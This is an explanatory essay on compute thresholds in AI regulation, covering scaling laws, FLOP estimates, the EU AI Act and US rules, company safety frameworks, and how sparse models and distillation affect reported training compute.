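# Compute thresholds in AI regulation: the challenge from sparse models, distillation and inference-time reasoning

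## Training compute and the argument for using it as a trigger

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a rule applies to an AI model or its developer. A company that uses more operations than this to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26. The argument for these thresholds is that regulators should look at the most capable models first, and a model that took a great deal of computation to train is probably one of them.

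Three developments have made the number of operations used in training a less reliable guide to what the finished model can do. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given piece of text, some learn from the outputs of stronger models, and many now get better answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. How much this matters depends on what the count measures and what its defenders want to use it for.

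### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. One token covers about four characters of English.

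Training adjusts a model's parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Post-training is any training after pretraining. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training on example instructions and on human preferences between answers, which turn a text predictor into a usable assistant.

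Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better prediction. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when developers use the compute well. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. This pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

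Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Compute, C, is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one term only by increasing the other. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). At these values, both terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and loss falls smoothly towards E as compute increases. A developer who has trained a few small models can therefore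 predict roughly what loss a large one will reach.

It is less clear why the penalties follow power laws, but the statistics of language may not be the cause. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small two-layer models learned to predict random walks on a random graph. Power laws fitted their loss better than exponentials did, even though the data contained no power law.

The curve gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, and developers do not always reach it. Gopher, an older model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Their rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio is best only for training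 loss at a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately go far beyond it to get small models that are cheap to run. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B at 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter. For a given training method, then, a compute figure is closer to an upper limit on a model's quality than a measure of it.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a short derivation gives a good estimate of it.

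Nearly all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. When a token passes through, each parameter multiplies an incoming number, and the product goes into a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter, or 2N for the forward pass. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. For each one it needs to know how the loss depends on the parameter itself and how it depends on the number that came in, since the layer before needs the latter. Each of these again costs a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and over D tokens:

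C ≈ 6ND

The estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues and is still standard. N is the number of parameters active for a given token, which in a dense model is all of them.

The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, with passages of about 8,000 tokens, including it adds roughly 4% to the estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that training mostly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more would need a more precise formula.

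Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because it is dense and Meta published the figures. Its main training run used 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with the total Meta reports. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak actually achieved. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each managing about 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 6.6 × 10^18 for the whole cluster. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 67 days. The European Commission accepts either method in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), provided that, in the developer's best judgement, the error is within 30%.

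### Capacity, use and effective compute

People also use the word "compute" for things that a training threshold does not count. One is capacity, the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes capacity the car's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, running at that speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Capacity shows what the owner of the chips could train, but the owner might use them to answer customers' questions instead.

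Inference-time compute is the FLOP a trained model uses to answer questions. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 8 × 10^11 FLOP, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about one fifty-billionth of the compute used in training. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed 3D tokens, here about 47 trillion. A threshold on training compute does not count inference compute, whether it is used for millions of short answers or for very long reasoning on one hard problem.

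Effective compute is meant to make models from different years comparable. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations, so the raw count understates how capable newer models are. Effective compute multiplies training compute by a factor for those improvements, which gives the FLOP that older methods would have needed for the same result. If a new method halves the compute needed, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues cite pre-2025 research which found that algorithmic progress had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later.

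In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance should set the efficiency factor in effective compute, or when in a model's development to measure it. A method might halve the compute needed to reach a given loss but cut the compute needed to reach a given score on a mathematics test by a factor of ten. For this reason, they advised regulators against using effective compute, though they thought it suitable inside companies.

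### Two errors

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that falls below it or needlessly cover a harmless one above it, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the most advanced models had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A threshold one order of magnitude lower would have given a wide margin of safety but covered many harmless models, while one above 10^26 would have covered only a few future models, with some chance of missing a dangerous one.

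The two errors have different consequences. If the duty is to test a model and report the results, the developer of a needlessly covered model spends time and money, but the tests reveal the mistake. If the trigger misses a model, nobody has to examine it, so the trigger itself provides no way to find the mistake.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for compute thresholds comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

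1. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts.
2. Outsiders can check the figure.
3. Dangerous capability rises with training compute.
4. A high line spares most developers.
5. So training compute is a good first filter for finding the models that deserve a closer look.

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest policy case for using training compute as a trigger. They list six useful features of training compute: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is known before development and deployment, is open to outside verification, and tracks cost. Pistillo and colleagues make the case to a legal audience. They give a nearly identical list, along with three limits: compute is an imprecise indicator of risk, developers might get round a threshold, and the industry has no standard way of measuring and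 reporting compute. They also see uses for compute without a threshold. For example, a court could treat a model's training compute as one sign that its developer should have foreseen a harm.

Premise 1 is well supported for pretraining. A large run ties up thousands of chips for months, and Hoffmann and colleagues noted that developers can typically train such a model only once, so they fix the compute budget first. Meta chose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model by extrapolating from experiments of at most 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether it will cross the threshold. The model's abilities can't be tested that early because the model doesn't exist yet. Post-training is harder to account for. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about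 1% as much compute as pretraining. A year later, Erben and colleagues put the post-training share at around 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The case for premise 2 is that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A regulator can also compare the 6ND estimate with the hardware estimate. Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so the comparison could expose a developer who understates the total tenfold but couldn't settle a dispute about a model just under the threshold. Undeclared training runs are a bigger problem. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could detect them comprehensively without new legal powers or international agreements.

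The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines three claims: more compute lowers loss, lower loss increases capability, and greater capability increases risk. The scaling laws support the first claim. Meta provides good evidence for the second. Before pretraining its largest model, the company related compute to the probability that its small models assigned to correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then related that probability to accuracy. The resulting forecast of the largest model's accuracy extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

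Other abilities have improved less predictably with compute. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, where performance jumped. Compute is linked even more weakly to risk, because harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well society can defend itself. Some dangerous tools also need little compute. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that found tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours once it was repurposed to look for them. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", and the researcher Sara Hooker doubts that it is good enough even for the use they propose.

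Premise 3 also explains why they think a threshold is hard to evade. With a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a worse model, losing some of the capability that made it a concern. But a developer who changes the architecture or transfers capability from another model may not lose much.

As for premise 4, Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures cover only chip rental for the final training run, at a price they called optimistic. Few universities or small firms spend that much on one model. A fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller developers, though, because the amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years.

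Heim and Koessler propose using the FLOP count to select models for further scrutiny, not to measure how dangerous they are, and so do Pistillo and colleagues. This is a more modest claim than critics sometimes allow. Heim and Koessler argue that because the metric is crude, it should trigger cheap, provisional duties such as notification and testing, and the test results should decide which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to the approach of the United States Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. Pistillo and colleagues add that any threshold needs a procedure for updating it.

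It would therefore count against the argument if dangerous models regularly fell below the threshold, or if so many harmless models exceeded it that regulators had no time to examine them. A single huge but harmless model does not count against it.

How strong premise 3 must be depends on what the threshold is for. If a fixed number of FLOP is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, algorithmic progress alone will make it inaccurate within a few years. Erben and colleagues recommend a less demanding use: picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. This only requires compute to rank models from the same period roughly correctly, and the threshold can change as the models do.

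## What existing laws and company frameworks count

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 51, a model is classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats training compute as evidence of such capabilities and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise.

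A company that places a model of this class on the EU market, wherever the company is based, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It also loses the exemptions the Act gives open-source developers. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

### Notification and rebuttal

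The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A developer has to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the Commission can receive the notice before training starts. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep track of compute for as long as the model is in use, because later training could raise the total above the threshold. In the notice, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how it was estimated.

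Article 52 lets the developer argue, in the same notice, that the model does not present systemic risks despite its compute. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the tools the model will use. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because in the Commission's view a model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risks even with good safeguards, which are part of how the developer manages those risks.

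Heim and Koessler wanted a crude metric like compute to trigger only light, provisional duties at first. The EU AI Act is stricter, because all the duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold and filing a rebuttal does not suspend them. They end only if the Commission accepts the rebuttal, and the developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The rebuttal helps with models that are covered needlessly, because the Commission's standard for "high-impact" changes over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have been among the most advanced in 2024 and far behind two years later, and its developer could cite that as evidence. But each developer has to make its own case, and the Commission has to decide each one.

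Models that the compute threshold misses are harder to deal with. The legal test is capability, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP already belongs in the class if it matches the most advanced models. However, its developer does not have to notify anyone, because that duty arises only when a model meets a condition that creates the presumption. At present those conditions all depend on compute, so the Commission would have to find the model by other means.

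### What goes into the European count

Under the EU AI Act, the compute count covers more than the final training run. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The count therefore excludes the inference-time compute that users consume after deployment, however much it improves the answers.

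Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. If a developer merges the weights of several models or starts from an existing model's weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too.

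A developer who trains on private synthetic data must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

Several other things are also exempt:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
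- exploratory research that only teaches the developer's staff something
- training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- training of the parent model in distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the parent, or teacher)

The last exemption can greatly reduce the compute a developer reports. Suppose a developer uses a private copy of a 405-billion-parameter teacher to write a trillion tokens, keeps a tenth of them, and trains an 8-billion-parameter student from scratch on those. Generating the text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Training the student takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4.8 × 10^21. The developer would report about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Adding the teacher's own training, at 3.8 × 10^25, would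 bring the total to nearly four times the threshold. If the synthetic text were public, the student's count would fall to 4.8 × 10^21. The exemption for public data does not depend on who generated the data, so on a literal reading a developer could reduce the count by publishing it.

When the same company makes both teacher and student, the guidelines can be read in two ways. They treat whatever a developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle, and the Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models, so a small version distilled from a covered model could inherit its status. But the exemption for a parent's training compute applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which would matter only if the Commission sometimes counted the student's compute from zero. The position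 is clearer for a rival company that distils the same teacher, because its student is a separate model and the teacher's training compute is not counted.

### Smaller models and modified models

The Commission uses a second figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models are general-purpose. A model above this level normally qualifies if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The figure is only an indicator, so a versatile model trained with less compute can also qualify. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify if transcription is all it does well.

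The 10^23 FLOP threshold derives from a parameter count in Recital 98 of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. The Commission converted this into FLOP because compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one number. The two measures can give different results. In the Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and is above the threshold, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 and is below it. Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts towards 10^23, so generating synthetic data is excluded, although it counts towards the 10^25 threshold.

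As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

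It makes sense to measure a change to a model as a fraction of the original's compute. Training on the same amount of new data takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, so a fixed number of FLOP would treat small and large models unequally. But the rule leaves a gap near the main threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold. The second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so the rule of thumb does not make it the provider, and the first company did not make the change. The Commission would have to assess such cases individually or use its power to designate models.

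### Designation below the threshold

Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya): the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on capability tests, its autonomy and access to tools, and its reach among businesses and other users.

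None of the technical criteria has a numerical threshold. The parameter criterion does not distinguish a model's total parameters from those it uses for a given token, although the two counts can differ greatly in a sparse model. Distillation and inference-time compute are not separate criteria, but the Commission could still designate a distilled model, or one that reasons for a long time, based on its test results. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new reasons.

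Designation is the Act's main safeguard against models that the compute threshold misses, but it was slow to become usable. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (summer 2026) reported that the 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting.

The Commission's pages on Article 51, the guidelines and the start of enforcement mention no designation of a model below 10^25. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually become public.

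### Enforcement and the dispute over 10^25

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

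The AI Office soon began to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties.

The threshold had not changed by then. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment to the article. The EU did amend the Act that year through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, lists no other amendment.

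The European Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the Act requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission has also raised the possibility of adding further thresholds, and Recital 111 calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold.

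Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. By April 2026 it still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months.

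That number seems too high for a threshold meant to capture the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues thought 10 to 20 models a sensible target. If tens of new models cross the threshold within months, the AI Office will have to examine many that are well behind the leading models or decide a large number of rebuttals. Raising the threshold would reduce that work, but distilled models and others whose training compute understates their capabilities would then fall further below it. The French and German argument addresses only the problem of too many models crossing the threshold.

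### United States federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first American measure to use a compute threshold for AI models. It required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and the results of their safety tests. The order defined these as models that work across many contexts, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

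The order gave no exact parameter count and did not specify whether a sparse model's inactive parameters would count. It based reporting requirements on compute until the Commerce Department could set better technical conditions. The interim threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because specialised biological models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

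A separate reporting duty applied to computing clusters that were in a single data centre and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A Commerce Department rule published that same month, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have required companies to get a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A more recent proposal would set a federal threshold at 10^25 operations.

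### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act adopted the 10^26 figure, defining a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than that many integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler had recommended in 2024 that post-training be counted.

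California's definition does not mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model, and it has no parameter test. A "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold in training the model. A company that uses a small amount of compute to fine-tune someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer by doing so, and California has no equivalent of the European guidelines' one-third rule for companies that modify models.

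The law then divides developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model when deploying it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.

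The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It has to consider whether developers could tell in advance if the law would apply to them, and how easily outsiders could verify this. Both considerations favour compute over capability tests. Unlike the European Commission, the department cannot change the compute threshold on its own.

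New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly in the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A distilled model could therefore be covered even if its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations, but not if its compute cost $5 million or less.

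Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 under an agreement to rewrite it to follow California's law. The agreed version keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the tests based on compute spending with California's $500 million revenue test. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended definition may not include the distillation clause, since California's law has no such clause.

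### Company frameworks

AI companies also adopted compute triggers, but for the narrower purpose of deciding when to retest a model for dangerous capabilities. Their safety frameworks based these triggers on growth in effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase.

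These multiples measured change since the last round of testing, so they did not go out of date the way a fixed FLOP threshold does. They counted better algorithms as well as raw compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time intervals for testing, because fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model with little extra compute. Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold multiple and added six months' worth of such improvements as a second trigger.

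Later versions rely much less on these multiples. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model it plans to release, along with agents that substantially advance the state of the art. It also covers unexpectedly capable distilled models, making it one of the few instruments to address distillation by name. Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 ties assessment to the first release of a new frontier model and to meaningful gains in later versions. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, is built around risk reports every three to six months. In all of these frameworks, the safeguards depend on the capability level a model reaches.

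Companies can drop compute triggers more easily than regulators can, because they have their own models and can test them at any time, while a regulator first has to learn that a model exists.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Parameters | Training FLOP | Distillation | Inference after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk presumption (in force) | Not counted | More than 10^25, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Teacher's training excluded; private data generation included | Not counted |
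| EU designation under Annex XIII (in force) | A criterion, without a number | A criterion, without a number | No criterion; capability tests could reveal the effect | No criterion; capability tests could reveal the effect |
| EU indicator for general-purpose models (in use) | One billion parameters was the starting point | More than 10^23, parameter updates only | Teacher's training excluded | Not counted |
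| EU rule for modified models (in use) | Not counted | More than a third of the original's compute | No separate rule | Not counted |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | "At least tens of billions" | More than 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence data | No rule | Not counted |
| California SB 53 (took effect January 2026) | Not counted | More than 10^26, including later training | No rule | Not counted |
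| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Not counted | More than 10^26 | Covered in the June 2025 text if compute cost over $5 million | Not counted |
| Early company frameworks (replaced) | Not counted | Two-, four- or sixfold growth in effective compute | No separate rule | Not counted |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 versions | Not counted | No fixed multiple | OpenAI covers unexpectedly capable distilled models | Not counted; can affect capability tests |

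## Sparse models: total parameters, active parameters and compute

In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token, so more parameters mean more computation per token. A sparse model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token, so its size can be measured by its total parameters or by those active per token. In recent models, the total is about thirty times the active number. A regulator who uses parameter counts has to choose between these measures. Sparse models also complicate regulation based on FLOP, because they need less computation to reach the same level of performance.

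### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Most large sparse language models are mixtures of experts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which relates the token to the text before it, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

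DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 61 layers, and 58 of them work this way. Each of the 58 has 256 experts that compete for tokens and one shared expert that processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the procedure:

1. The token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, u. Each competing expert i has its own list of 7,168 numbers, e_i, learned in training. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1: s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i).
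2. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. The selected experts and the shared expert process the token. The layer's output is h = u + F_shared(u) + Σ g_i F_i(u), where F is what an expert computes and the sum runs over the eight selected experts.

If a layer selected only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. The selected experts may be entirely different for the next token, or for the same token in the next layer.

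During training, a router can start to select a few experts too often, which leaves the others with little training data. DeepSeek counters this by giving each expert a bias, a number added to its score only when the router selects the top eight experts. After every training step, DeepSeek lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones.

### Why memory and computation diverge

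Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.3 billion parameters in the 257 experts of one layer, 187 million in the attention block and 1.8 million in the router. Each token uses only nine of the experts, which hold 396 million parameters. Including attention and the router, the layer has about 585 million active parameters out of 11.5 billion. The 58 layers of this kind have 34 billion active parameters out of 667 billion. The three ordinary layers and the vocabulary tables bring the model's totals to roughly 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion.

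The memory a sparse model needs depends on its total parameters, because the next token may require any of the experts and the operator has to keep all of them loaded. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,250 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each.

Computation depends on the active parameters. An expert that the router does not select does no multiplications in the forward pass, and the backward pass skips it too because it had no part in the prediction. This is why N in the formula 6ND counts only the active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared this estimate with a more detailed count of each component's operations, and the ratio between the two stayed close to one at every level of sparsity. The router must score every expert, so its computation grows with the number of experts,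 but in DeepSeek-V3 it accounts for only about 0.3% of a layer's active parameters.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the sparse model took a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters trained on the same data would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

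The hardware figures confirm that the smaller number, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is correct. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pretraining. At that total, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second, a little less than the 400 trillion Meta achieved with its H100s. To perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, each chip would have had to run about fifteen times as fast as Meta's.

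The Llama model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly twelve times as much as V3. DeepSeek compared the two base models (before post-training) under the same test settings. V3 scored 64.4 to Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; 61.6 to 49.0 on the MATH problems; and 65.2 to 54.9 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Llama scored higher on a few tests, including the high-school RACE reading-comprehension questions, with 56.8 to V3's 51.3. Llama was also slightly better at predicting text, with 0.542 bits per byte to V3's 0.548 (lower is better).

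So in 2024 a model below the EU threshold matched or beat one at nearly four times the threshold on most of these tests. Sparsity doesn't explain the whole difference. V3 came out five months after Llama and was trained on different data. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code compared with its previous model, and V3's largest leads over Llama were on exam questions wholly or partly in Chinese. The two models were nearly level on the text prediction test, which probably depends less on the choice of training data.

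### The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

The same calculation works for newer models whose developers publish their size and training data. These are mostly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. These figures imply 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes its successor, which continued training from K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, bringing the combined training compute to about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

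DeepSeek's next generation consists of two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Its pretraining compute comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3% below the EU threshold. This excludes post-training, which Erben and colleagues put at around 20% for the earlier DeepSeek-R1. A similar share would raise V4-Pro's total to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek judges that the model trails the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests.

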